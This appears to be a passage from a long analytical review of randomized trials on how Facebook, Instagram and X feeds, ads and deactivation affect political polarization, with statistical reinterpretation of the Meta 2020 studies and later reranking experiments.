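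If the effect is real, Facebook would have favoured one candidate in 2020 without widening the gap between the parties. That could happen if Trump's campaign used the platform better than Biden's, or if the posts people saw favoured him on balance. Most of this effect would not show up in measures of polarization, which rise when Democrats and Republicans move apart, because a shift of both groups toward the same candidate largely cancels out. Consistent with this, leaving Facebook increased polarization over issues among strong Democrats and decreased it among strong Republicans, though the decrease was not significant. Both changes could reflect people moving toward Democratic positions.

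### A feed without political advertisements

The trial of political advertising was the last to be published in a journal, in March 2026, as *The effects of political advertising on Facebook and Instagram* by Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues. For the six weeks before the election, Meta removed all political ads from the feeds of randomly chosen users and replaced them with non-political ads. The sample was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram, about three-quarters of whom completed the final survey. For a third group, on Facebook only, Meta removed just the ads that campaigns had targeted using their own data, such as lists of supporters' contact details or records of visits to a campaign website.

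These targeted ads, which worry critics most, made up 62% of the political ads that the Facebook control group saw. But the group's records don't fit the idea that campaigns were quietly working to sway wavering voters. Democrats saw mostly Democratic ads and Republicans saw mostly Republican ones. Strong partisans saw the most presidential ads, and people who said they were undecided saw fewer political ads than those who had decided. Of the presidential ads on Facebook, 46% asked for donations and 26% tried to persuade.

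Most users also saw few political ads. Facebook users in the control group saw an average of 23 a week, but the median user saw 9 and the top 1% saw 175 or more. On Instagram, the median user saw fewer than 2.

The researchers found no significant effect on any of their nine main outcomes. For affective polarization, issue polarization, knowledge, participation and belief in the election's legitimacy, the intervals rule out effects above 0.043 SD. For opinions of Trump, they rule out effects above 0.024 SD. The intervals on turnout exclude effects larger than about 0.7 percentage points. (The paper prints the limit as 0.0069 percentage points, a precision that a sample of this size could not reach, so the number is almost certainly a proportion.)

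In this trial, the Trump vote score also rose by 0.027 among people who lost only the targeted ads, about as much as it had fallen when people left Facebook. Before adjustment, the evidence for this was stronger than for the deactivation result (p = 0.0069 against 0.015). Allcott and colleagues nevertheless treat it as chance. Removing all political ads, including the targeted ones, had no such effect. The rise also came from people likely to see few ads, who should have been affected least. With nine outcomes and three treatments, a 5% threshold would produce between one and two false positives on average even if ads did nothing, and the trial produced two significant results. This result shows how easily a vote effect of this size can appear by chance.

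Although the trial detected no effect on opinions, the ads were cheap enough that even an effect too small for it to detect could have made them worth buying. The researchers' brief for the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that $1,000 of additional spending brought at most 8.7 votes from people who would not otherwise have voted, and the true number could be zero. Earlier research estimates about 6 votes per $1,000 for television.

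### The trials side by side

The table gives the effect of each treatment on affective polarization. A negative number means that the treated group became less polarized.

| Treatment | Duration | Sample | Effect (SD) | 95% interval (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chronological feed, Facebook | 3 months | about 23,000 | smaller than 0.03 | about 0.03 either side |
| Chronological feed, Instagram | 3 months | about 21,000 | not significant | not given here; trial could detect 0.032 |
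| No reshares, Facebook | 3 months | about 23,000 | smaller than 0.03 | about 0.03 either side |
| Fewer like-minded posts, Facebook | 3 months | 23,377 | smaller than 0.03 | about 0.03 either side |
| Deactivation, Facebook | 6 weeks (control group 1 week) | 19,857 | −0.031 | −0.062 to −0.000 |
| Deactivation, Instagram | 6 weeks (control group 1 week) | 15,585 | −0.030 | −0.064 to 0.003 |
| No political ads, Facebook | 6 weeks | 36,906 | not significant | excludes effects above 0.043 |
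| No political ads, Instagram | 6 weeks | 25,925 | not significant | excludes effects above 0.043 |

The deactivation rows apply to people who stayed off the platform because they were paid to. The other rows are averages over everyone in the treated group. The distinction matters less for those rows because Meta changed the feeds itself, so participants had little opportunity to avoid the change.

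### Segregated audiences and the spread of misinformation

Two further papers report observational studies of Facebook. *Asymmetric ideological segregation in exposure to political news on Facebook* (2023), which Iyer summarizes, tracked political news links among 208 million American adults from September 2020 to January 2021. The researchers compared the people who could have seen each story with those who did see it and those who clicked on it, reacted to it or shared it.

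The segregation index for news people saw was about 0.35, on a scale from 0, where conservatives and liberals saw the same sites, to 1, where the sites they saw never overlapped. For example, if the average conservative saw news from sites whose audience was 70% conservative, and the average liberal saw news from sites whose audience was 35% conservative, the index would be the difference, 0.35.

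Liberal and conservative audiences were more separated at each step from potential audience to actual audience to engagement. The paper attributes this to both the ranking algorithm and users' social connections, and the chronological-feed trial suggests that social connections matter a lot. Content from Pages and groups had more one-sided audiences than content from friends, since politics influences people's choice of friends less than their choice of Pages. Far more sites and stories had almost entirely conservative audiences than almost entirely liberal ones, and most of the stories that Meta's fact-checking partners rated false had conservative audiences.

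Political news links made up only 3.9% of what users saw. An audience can therefore be sharply divided over political news even when it is a small part of anyone's feed. That small share is why the experiments changed users' exposure to political news only modestly.

*The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook during the US 2020 Election* (2024) traced how posts spread between July 2020 and February 2021. The researchers represented each post's spread as a tree, with the original at the root and a branch for every reshare, and analysed the 12.1 million posts that users shared at least 100 times. Most posts reached people directly from a Page with a large following, and few spread through long chains of reshares.

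Misinformation was the exception, spreading in deeper trees, with more steps from person to person. But these trees gained fewer reshares at each step and grew more slowly than past research had claimed. A tiny minority of users, who tended to be older and more conservative, spread most of it. The count of misinformation is probably too low because it includes only posts that fact-checkers had rated. They checked mostly suspicious material, and the data contain 114,000 trees labelled false and about 2,000 labelled true.

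Views of large misinformation trees fell to nearly zero in the two weeks before the election. The researchers credit Meta's "break the glass" measures, temporary emergency changes to its feed ranking meant to reduce harmful content. No group of users went without the measures, so the timing is the main evidence that they worked. The control groups in the feed trials had these measures too, which is one reason critics dispute how far the null results apply to Facebook's feed in ordinary times.

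## What the 2020 null results rule out and what they leave open

If Meta's emergency measures made the control groups' feed unusually mild, the feed trials did not capture the full effect of ranking in an ordinary month. Critics also point out that participants' friends kept their usual feeds, that the changes lasted only weeks, and that Meta influenced what the researchers could test.

### The emergency measures

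Five social scientists criticized the chronological-feed trial in a letter that *Science* published in September 2024, according to *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024). *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) explains their argument that Meta introduced 63 temporary changes to the ranked feed during the trial, which Guess and colleagues did not report. Readers could therefore conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally shields people from untrustworthy sources, when it may have done so mainly under emergency settings.

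Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues tracked more than a thousand outlets over the year surrounding the trial, using a different Meta dataset that counts views of news links. The untrustworthy share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that overlapped with the trial.

Without the emergency measures, ranking would probably still have shown people fewer untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed, though by a smaller margin than the published 41%. As a rough calculation, if the untrustworthy share in the chronological feed is set at 100, the share in the ranked feed is 59. If the measures had cut the ranked figure by 24% throughout the trial, it would otherwise have been about 78, and the gap would be 22%. But the drop began around election day, so it covered just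 over half of the trial, and the gap would be about 32%. The two datasets also define untrustworthy sources differently, and Bagchi and colleagues warn that a surge of false claims about the election may have affected their estimate.

*Science* responded to the letter with an editorial titled "Context matters in social media." The editorial said Meta's measures may have swayed the paper's conclusions, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*. Guess and colleagues had already acknowledged in the paper that a different alternative to Facebook's ranking might have given different results. That caveat doesn't fully answer the letter's objection that Facebook's own ranking changed partway through the study.

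The project's later work is better evidence on attitudes. *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026), co-authored by Joshua Tucker, reports a trial that cut feed exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% on both platforms, roughly three times the drop that Bagchi and colleagues measured. The cut had no measurable effect on attitudes. If the emergency measures had hidden a polarizing effect by removing misinformation, a much larger removal should have revealed some of that effect. But this trial also took place during the 2020 election, when Meta may already have reduced such content for everyone, and the average user saw little of it to begin with.

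The criticism applies less to the deactivation trial because it ended on election day. Nothing Meta did afterwards could have changed what the control group saw during the treatment, although Meta already had some measures in force before the vote.

Bagchi and colleagues also raise a problem that reanalysis cannot fix. Platforms do not register changes to their algorithms in advance, as the researchers did with their study plans, and the public still does not know when most of the 63 changes were made or what effect they had. A company that knows researchers are studying its feed could temporarily adjust it to seem less harmful.

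### Changing one user's feed or everyone's

Meta made the changes only for the participants, so none of the trials could measure a platform-wide effect. Allcott and colleagues list this among the limits of their deactivation trial. They note that if many people left Facebook, or if it closed, that could alter how people get information and what news outlets cover.

Suppose a ranked feed directly adds 0.5 degrees to a user's affective polarization, and the user moves another 0.6 degrees, through conversation and shared posts, for every degree their friends move. A trial with participants who weren't friends with one another would measure 0.5 degrees. If everyone's feed changed, each person's shift x would satisfy x = 0.5 + 0.6x, which gives 1.25 degrees, two and a half times the measured effect. The general multiplier is 1/(1 − r), where r is the fraction passed on. A tenfold multiplier through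 friends alone would require r = 0.9, so people would have to absorb nearly all of their friends' changes.

If people react against friends who become more partisan, r is negative, the multiplier is below one, and the platform-wide effect is smaller than the measured one. Also, r doesn't account for how politicians and publishers respond when the feed promotes different posts, which could make the platform-wide effect larger or smaller.

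Researchers could measure part of the difference by treating people in groups. Kevin Arceneaux and colleagues, who ran the French deactivation trial in *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, suggest paying circles of friends to leave Facebook together. This would reveal effects that spread between friends, but not changes in what politicians write, because a politician with a national audience would have no reason to write differently after a few hundred groups had left.

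### Weeks of treatment after years of exposure

Most participants had used Facebook for years before the trials, so the trials tested whether several weeks of a different feed would undo part of any effect the usual feed had already had. The answer depends on how quickly such effects fade. If they fade at a constant rate once the cause stops, that rate determines the fraction that would have disappeared after six weeks.

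| Time for half the effect to fade | Fraction gone after six weeks | Long-run effect as a multiple of the measured one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 65% | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 16% | 6 |
| 1 year | 8% | 12 |
| 3 years | 3% | 35 |

A small measured effect therefore means a small long-run effect only if the influence of feeds fades within a few months. Evidence on persuasion generally suggests that effects do fade quickly. Iyer quotes a passage in which Nyhan and colleagues describe the effects of information on opinions as often small and temporary. But dislike of the other party that has become part of someone's identity may last much longer than an opinion picked up from an advertisement, so this evidence may not apply to it.

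In *Facebook scores your politics with a number*, an episode of the podcast Reimagining the Internet, Brendan Nyhan responded to the objection that the trials were too short. Asked whether the null results meant that social media is hard to fix or that it affects politics less than people think, he said it affects politics less. He said rigorous studies of campaign advertising find extremely small effects, even though every second of an ad is designed to persuade, and most of what people see on Facebook isn't. The host added that most political science experiments last much less than three months. The trials were therefore long by the field's standards, but that doesn't show that three months is long enough.

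Comparing heavy users with light ones gives some evidence on longer exposure, since heavy users have often been so for years. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) tracked the devices of 624 Americans during the 2020 campaign and 1,010 during the Covid-19 pandemic, and asked them to judge claims then spreading widely on social media. Time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter or YouTube had no significant relationship with how well people told true claims from false ones. This is reassuring about beliefs, but the study can't rule out other differences between heavy and light users, and its surveys did not cover polarization.

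The project's timing is a further difficulty. Michael Wagner, its independent observer, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*, that an election is probably when researchers are least likely to find a fall in polarization. Ideally, he said, they would have started almost two years before the vote and treated some people early and others late. The project got its opportunity only in the spring of 2020.

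### Research by permission

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) states that the outside researchers had "full operational and intellectual independence throughout". Munger's *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* counts 18 uses of the word "independent" in the company's press release. Wagner, who observed about 350 online meetings and interviewed both sides, trusted the results but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and does not recommend it as a model for future collaborations.

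Wagner's criticism is mostly about what the academics could not do. They could switch off ranking or pay people to leave, but Meta refused when some of them proposed new kinds of feed that might reduce polarization. Meta held the raw records, so the academics had to follow some analyses on shared screens. Meta also turned down one team's request for data on who was connected to whom, but after *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher remarked that the team could have used network data. Wagner could not tell whether this was concealment or a misunderstanding, though former employees had told him that Meta's researchers would answer precise questions truthfully and volunteer little.

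Meta also influenced the order of publication. Its researchers told Wagner that they expected the platform experiments to show the smallest effects, and they recommended finishing those papers first. They had an innocent reason, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to place in leading journals, but the first headlines were about null results. Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, said the papers added to evidence that key features of its platforms "alone" do not cause harmful polarization. *Science* objected to his interpretation, and Wagner agreed, saying that no serious researcher had claimed social media was the only cause.

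None of this suggests that anyone altered the results, and two of the project's academics have defended its independence. González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), in *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, reject the charge that researchers let industry partners control how they coded their variables. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* argues that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. The like-minded trial, for example, depended on Facebook's model of each user's politics. Nyhan defends the model on the grounds that its scores predicted how participants voted and which party they identified with in the project's surveys. This is good evidence that the scores measured politics, although outsiders still couldn't recreate them.

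Because the academics were limited in what they could try, the 2020 trials tested only existing feeds, or existing feeds with something removed. They cannot show how much a feed designed to change attitudes might do. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (2025), from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, notes that experiments on feeds usually need the platform's cooperation, which is rare. Since the 2020 trials, researchers have found a way to rerank X's feed without the platform's permission, as described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024).

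### Scaling up a small effect

Tom Cunningham's blog analysis put the effects of the three Facebook feed trials on affective polarization below 0.03 SD. Affective polarization in the United States rose by about 1.1 SD over 40 years. He describes the trials as cutting one person's exposure to political content on Facebook by 15% for about a month and a half, while that person's friends and family saw no change and after Facebook had already reduced partisan content sharply. Allowing roughly for these limits, he thinks the aggregate effect of social media is likely 10 or 20 times what the trials would measure. He concludes that the results are consistent with social media having caused the whole rise.

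Multiplying 0.03 SD by 20 gives 0.6 SD, a little over half of the 1.1 SD rise. To account for the full rise, the measured effect would have to be 0.055 SD. The confidence intervals extend about 0.03 SD on either side of the estimates, so an estimate just under 0.03 SD would be consistent with a true effect of nearly 0.06 SD.

| Effect in the trials | Multiplied by 10 | Multiplied by 20 | Share of the 1.1 SD rise |
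| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 SD | 0.1 SD | 0.2 SD | 9–18% |
| 0.03 SD | 0.3 SD | 0.6 SD | 27–55% |
| 0.06 SD | 0.6 SD | 1.2 SD | 55–109% |

Cunningham's statement is therefore true only at the edge of the data, with the largest plausible effect and the largest multiplier together.

The deactivation trial, which appeared after his post, makes the larger numbers harder to defend. If a 15% cut in political content lowered polarization by 0.03 SD, and effects grow in proportion to the cut, leaving Facebook altogether should lower it by about 0.2 SD. Allcott and colleagues estimated a fall of 0.031 SD, with an interval ending at 0.062. Either the feed trials' true effects were well below 0.03 SD, or effects do not grow in proportion to the cut. Deactivation already removes everything on the platform, so the other factors would have to multiply its effect by 35 to explain the whole rise, or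 by 18 if the true effect is at the top of the interval.

The dates are an even bigger obstacle. By Cunningham's account, polarization grew steadily from 1978, decades before Facebook opened to the general public in 2006. At a steady rate, only about 0.37 SD of the rise came after 2006. Social media could account for all of that recent rise, though not the 40-year one, if its total effect were 12 times either the 0.03 SD limit or the deactivation estimate. A multiplier that large would need slow-fading effects, strong transmission between people, or large contributions from other platforms.

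The 1.1 SD figure also depends on the spread of attitudes in 1978, because it divides the index's rise from about 25 to 50 degrees by that year's SD. Cunningham is not sure whether the spread has grown since. If the SD is now 30 degrees, the same rise is only 0.83 SD, and a 0.6 SD effect would explain 72% of it.

### Evidence from national trends

Cunningham doubts that social media caused most of the rise in polarization, because the rise began long before social media existed and because, between 1996 and 2012, polarization grew fastest in the groups least likely to use the internet. Social media could also affect people who are offline, since politicians and television respond to what spreads online, but that alone would not explain why polarization grew faster among them. A more serious weakness is that the data end in 2012, before many older Americans joined Facebook.

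He also compares countries. Affective polarization rose in some of the dozen countries with long records and fell in others, with no clear connection to internet access or online news. If feeds polarized people everywhere, countries with heavy use should have moved in the same direction. Feeds could still have worsened divisions particular to the United States, which would make them a contributing cause that depends on local politics.

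Cunningham guesses from Pew data that social media supplies about a quarter of Americans' exposure to political news, and that cable television and talk radio supply similar shares of partisan media. He cites research that found cable news could explain an increase in polarization about as large as the one between 2000 and 2008.

A more direct test of platform-wide effects would compare towns or universities that already have a platform with those still waiting for it, where the order of arrival is unrelated to their politics. Whole communities change at once, so the comparison includes effects that pass between friends, although it misses changes in national politics that reach every place. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin used this approach in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) to study Facebook's spread across American colleges, but they measured students' mental health, not polarization.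 Facebook also had no feed ranked by engagement at that time, so comparing colleges this way measures the effect of a social network's arrival more than the effect of ranking.

### Other deactivation trials

People most often contrast the 2020 results with a finding from an earlier American trial, which paid participants to leave Facebook for about a month before the 2018 midterm elections. Allcott, Gentzkow and their colleagues reported that leaving reduced an index of political polarization by 0.16 SD, about five times the 2020 estimate for affective polarization. Their trial had fewer than a tenth as many participants as the 2020 Facebook trial.

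Cunningham disputes what the index measured. It combined seven items, and the largest effect was on a question about how often people had seen news that helped them understand each party's point of view. People who leave Facebook will see less news of that kind, and he argues that researchers wouldn't normally call the difference polarization. The original paper states that the result survives the removal of any single item. According to Cunningham, removing the news question halves the effect and raises the p-value to 0.09, above the usual 0.05 threshold. The questions also asked about the previous four weeks, which ties the answers closely to what people had just been reading.

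The 2018 trial found effects of −0.08 ± 0.08 SD and 0 ± 0.04 SD on the two measures closest to affective polarization. The 2020 estimate of −0.031 SD lies within both ranges, so the two trials agree much better than their headlines suggest. The later trial mainly narrowed the range.

A trial in Bosnia and Herzegovina had the opposite result. In July 2019, researchers had people leave Facebook for the week around the commemoration of the Srebrenica genocide. *Testing the Effects of Facebook Usage in an Ethnically Polarized Setting* reports that those who left had a lower opinion of other ethnic groups than those who stayed. One possible explanation is that those who stayed saw members of other groups express regret, while those who left talked mainly with people from their own group. *How do social media influence ethnic polarization*, from the NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, quotes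 lead researcher Nejla Ašimović as saying that leaving social media "is not a panacea to ethnic polarization", especially where people have few chances for good contact offline.

*Replicating the effects of Facebook deactivation in an ethnically polarized setting* (Ašimović, Nagler and Tucker, 2023) repeated the Bosnian trial in Cyprus. FORRT's *Testing the effects of Facebook usage in an ethnically polarized setting*, an entry in a database of replications, records that the repeat did not reproduce the main effect. The Bosnian result may have depended on the unusually painful week in which the trial ran, or it may have been partly chance.

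During the 2022 French presidential election, Arceneaux and colleagues randomly assigned about half of 2,246 Facebook users to leave the platform for several weeks in return for €80. This had close to zero effect on the gap between people's feelings toward their favoured and least-liked parties, or on the gap between their feelings toward citizens with and without a North African or other African immigrant background. But the trial had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it was at least 0.14 SD, over four times the 2020 estimate. Fewer than two in five of those assigned to leave reported staying off their feeds entirely, although the survey firm had checked that their accounts were inactive.

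Pooling the deactivation trials, the French researchers estimate an average effect on polarization of about zero. That average combines partisan feeling in America with ethnic feeling in Bosnia, and the effects in the two countries had opposite signs, so it could be near zero even if Facebook changes attitudes in both places. The pooled estimates for other outcomes are more consistent. Leaving Facebook raised well-being by about 0.05 SD and lowered political knowledge by about 0.09 SD.

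### What a bound can tell us about feeds

The 2020 trials are strong evidence against quick, broad effects. Someone who switches from a ranked to a chronological feed to become less partisan should expect little change within a few months.

A small average effect can include a large effect on a few people. A mean shift of 0.03 SD could come from 3% of users moving by a full SD while everyone else stayed the same. Nyhan and colleagues found no such group in their planned comparisons, but they could only compare groups defined by traits they had measured. This possibility matters most for content from untrustworthy sources, because a small minority of users see most of it.

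The trials provide much less evidence about slow effects. Affective polarization grows nationally by 0.021 to 0.026 SD a year, or less than 0.007 SD in three months. If feed ranking caused all of that growth, and switching it off stopped the growth without reversing any of it, the treated group would end the trial less than 0.007 SD below the control group. That is about a fifth of the smallest effect the chronological-feed trial could reliably detect. A trial of the same size would have to run for 15 to 18 months to reliably detect the difference.

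## Later experiments that altered the feed, and when attitudes moved

The 2020 trials removed ranking for people who had used it for years, so they are weak evidence about what happens when someone starts using a ranked feed, or when a ranker sorts posts by their content. Researchers outside the platforms have since tested both.

### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier and colleagues ran their trial on X between July and September 2023. YouGov, a polling company, recruited active American users, and 4,965 finished the study. The researchers randomly assigned each person to the chronological or the algorithmic feed and paid them to use it for an average of seven weeks. They analyzed the 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed separately from the 3,759 who began on the algorithmic feed, in each case comparing those assigned to switch feeds with those assigned to stay.

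Switching the algorithm on moved opinions to the right on policy priorities (0.11 SD), the criminal investigations into Donald Trump (0.08 SD) and the war in Ukraine (0.12 SD). People who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. An index of all these questions moved by 0.12 SD.

Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The index ended 0.017 SD higher, slightly further to the right if anything, and its p-value implies a margin of error of about ±0.04 SD. This experiment had three times as many people and would almost certainly have detected a fall of 0.12 SD.

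Switching the algorithm on or off did not change the researchers' combined measure of partisanship and affective polarization. For people who switched it on, the estimate was −0.004 SD, and the p-value implies a margin of error of only about 0.035 SD. The margin is that narrow because the analysis adjusts for people's earlier answers. It may be wider for affective polarization alone, because partisanship is especially stable.

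Chance is an unlikely explanation for the shift in opinions. The researchers report 14 main estimates, seven for each direction, and a 5% threshold would produce 0.7 false positives on average if the algorithm had no effect. Five estimates were significant, all for switching the algorithm on. The five results are not independent, since the same people answered every question and one of the five is the overall index, but that index has a p-value of 0.004.

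### What the algorithm showed people

The researchers also paid participants to run a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Llama 3, a language model from Meta, then labelled the posts by political leaning and type of account.

| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Political | 46.5 | 50.2 |
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
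| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| From political activists | 21.5 | 27.3 |
| From news outlets | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

The algorithm added only 2.5 conservative posts per 100. Liberal posts were about twice as common as conservative ones in both feeds, probably because more than twice as many participants were Democrats as Republicans. The types of accounts shown changed far more, with news outlets losing over half of their places in the feed, mostly to entertainers and activists.

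The shift in opinions came from Republicans and Independents, while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to test such differences reliably. The increase in conservative posts doesn't explain this pattern by itself, because their share of political posts rose more for Democrats (from 5.4% to 9.3%) than for Republicans and Independents (from 52.4% to 54.2%). The algorithm also gave both groups more posts by activists on their own side, so it may mainly have strengthened views that people already leaned toward.

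These feeds were also far more political than Facebook's, where political content made up 6.9% of what the median American user saw in 2020. The definitions of political content differ, but the gap is wide enough that the same relative change in ranking would affect many more political posts on X.

### Followed accounts and the missing effect of switching off

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Among participants who began on the chronological feed and shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. Those who switched were more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets.

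Accounts that people follow while using the algorithm still affect what they see after it is off, because those accounts' posts appear in the chronological feed too. At the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm had 9 more posts per 100 from conservative accounts than the other group's, an increase of 60%. The interval is wide, from 2.6 to 15.5, because the estimate is probably based on only about 150 people. Long-time users who switched the algorithm off did not change whom they followed, and the conservative share of what they saw did not fall significantly.

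New follows are unlikely to explain the whole 0.12 SD shift. If they did, each of the extra 3.7% of users who followed a conservative account would have had to move by more than 3 SD. Some people who already followed such accounts may have followed more of them, but most of the shift probably came from posts that the algorithm inserted directly. Those posts disappear when someone switches the algorithm off, so if opinions don't move back, some of the change must outlast the posts that caused it.

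The idea that first exposure has a lasting effect has another weakness. The algorithmic feed was X's default, so people on the chronological feed had to choose to switch, and many had probably used the algorithmic feed before. If early exposure has a permanent effect, it should already have affected them. However, the ranker may have promoted different accounts in summer 2023 from the ones they had seen earlier.

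The asymmetry could also come from differences between the users rather than from the feed. Random assignment makes the comparison fair within each starting group, but not between the groups. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were somewhat older, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. Reweighting each group to match the other on such traits did not remove the asymmetry. But Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might affect both which feed people choose and how they react to a change.

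They see support for their explanation in the deactivation trials. Leaving a platform cuts people off from the accounts they follow, and people who left Facebook in 2020 reported fewer net votes for Trump. But that estimate missed its significance threshold and could be due to chance.

### Reactions and attempts to check the result

Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) collected comments from four outside academics, who all praised the study's design. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, considers the result complementary to the Meta findings. He thinks the algorithm amplified whatever drew engagement, which happened to be conservative content in that place and period, so similar ranking could push opinion another way elsewhere. Celia Díaz Catalán of the Complutense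 University of Madrid pointed out that nobody knows whether the effect grows or fades over time.

No other team seems to have repeated the attitude measurements, but an audit supports the findings about content. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) compared X's "For You" and "Following" feeds and found 39% more toxic content and 32% more polarizing content in "For You". The algorithm showed left-leaning accounts more than 22% more right-leaning content and right-leaning accounts 17% less left-leaning content. If X now ranks the "Following" feed too, as the German election audit reported, that feed is a less clean baseline than it was in 2023.

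A trial that changes the feed only for scattered individuals could also miss the benefits of switching everyone to a chronological feed. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) analyses a whole online debate and finds that a chronological feed consistently makes it less segregated. Gauthier and colleagues found no change in individuals' affective polarization, but the two results are compatible because people can see more from the other side without liking it better.

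### Moving hostile posts up or down

Changing the order of posts or the mix of sources affects hostile content only indirectly. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) targeted hostile content directly in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. *Science* published a later version in 2025. A language model scored each political post on eight features, including hostility toward the other party, support for partisan violence or undemocratic practices, and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. The study classified a post as hostile if it had at least four of the eight.

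The researchers recruited American Democrats and Republicans who used X, and excluded the roughly one in four whose feeds contained less than 5% political or social content. A browser extension reranked the "For You" feed as it loaded. The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, and the extension left feeds unchanged for the first three days. In one experiment, with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the treated group's feeds. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts from other participants' feeds and inserted ones that matched the user's own politics.

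The main outcome was warmth toward people in the opposing party, rated on the standard feeling thermometer from 0 to 100. The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their own control group did (interval 0.15 to 4.06). People who had seen more hostile posts rated it 2.48 degrees colder than theirs did (interval 0.17 to 4.79). In short surveys placed inside the feed, the first group was 3.24 degrees warmer and the second 2.56 degrees colder.

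Each confidence interval for the follow-up survey comes within 0.2 degrees of zero. Estimates that barely reach significance tend to overstate the true effect, so the real changes may be smaller than 2 degrees. But the two experiments used separate groups of people, and attitudes moved in the predicted direction in both. If hostile posts had no effect, the chance of both results being this strong would be about one in 3,000.

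Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, about 17 of them hostile. The reduction cut hostile posts by 91%, or roughly 15 a day, while the increase raised them by 23%, or about four. Yet the two changes in warmth were nearly the same size. Adding a hostile post may have more effect than removing one, or the true effects may differ in size by an amount that the wide intervals hide.

Even so, the reduction was far larger than in the Facebook trial of like-minded sources, where people saw about one fewer uncivil post a day. The definitions of "uncivil" and "hostile" differ, but such a small change hardly tested whether hostility polarizes people.

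Anger and sadness also changed, by 4 to 5 points out of 100 in the in-feed surveys, but these changes had disappeared by the follow-up survey. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the effect on warmth also fades after the reranking stops. About three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no impact on their experience, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

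The researchers found no significant change in time spent, sessions, likes or reposts, but a trial this small could easily miss a change that matters to a company. For instance, the repost rate was 1.07% among people shown more hostile posts and 0.52% in their control group, yet the difference was not significant.

### Five redesigned rankers on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X for much longer. They held a competition for ranking algorithms meant to benefit society, chose three of the entries and added two rankers of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension applied either one of these five rankers or the platform's ordinary ranking to the feeds of 9,386 Americans.

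Two of the rankers promoted "bridging" posts, which show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and careful reasoning. The table gives each ranker's effect on an index of affective polarization and on time spent on Facebook and X. The index combines a feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends in each party.

| Ranker | What it changed | Polarization (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) |
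| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uprank Bridging | Moved bridging posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also moved insults, threats and outrage down | −0.042 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both parties would value | −0.011 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
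| Add News | Added news from 95 reliable outlets, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 | −0.38 | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | | −0.027 | −0.37 | +0.32 |

Taken together, the rankers lowered the index by 0.027 SD, with an interval of roughly −0.05 to −0.003. Only Add News and the version that also demoted toxic posts had significant effects on their own. The five estimates are too close together, given their margins of error, to show which ranker works best.

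On the thermometer alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other party fell by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This result is significant only at the 10% level, and its confidence interval just includes zero. People felt a little warmer toward the other party and a little cooler toward their own, though neither change was significant on its own.

Stray and colleagues also found a small rise in general trust in other people. They found no detectable change in well-being, empathy for the other side, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news, even though Add News was meant to make people better informed. Across all five rankers, people reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038 SD), mostly because of Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, which both added posts from accounts the user had not chosen.

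The effect may come mostly from X. When the researchers dropped everyone who had used X before the rankers started, the fall in polarization shrank to 0.015 SD and was no longer statistically significant, but the confidence interval for this smaller group is wide enough to include the original estimate.

Most of the limitations would make the measured effect too small. The extension worked only in desktop browsers, so participants' phones showed their normal feeds. The last survey took place in January, after people had used the new rankers for about three or four months. Only 3,739 people answered it, but those who dropped out were not concentrated in any one group.

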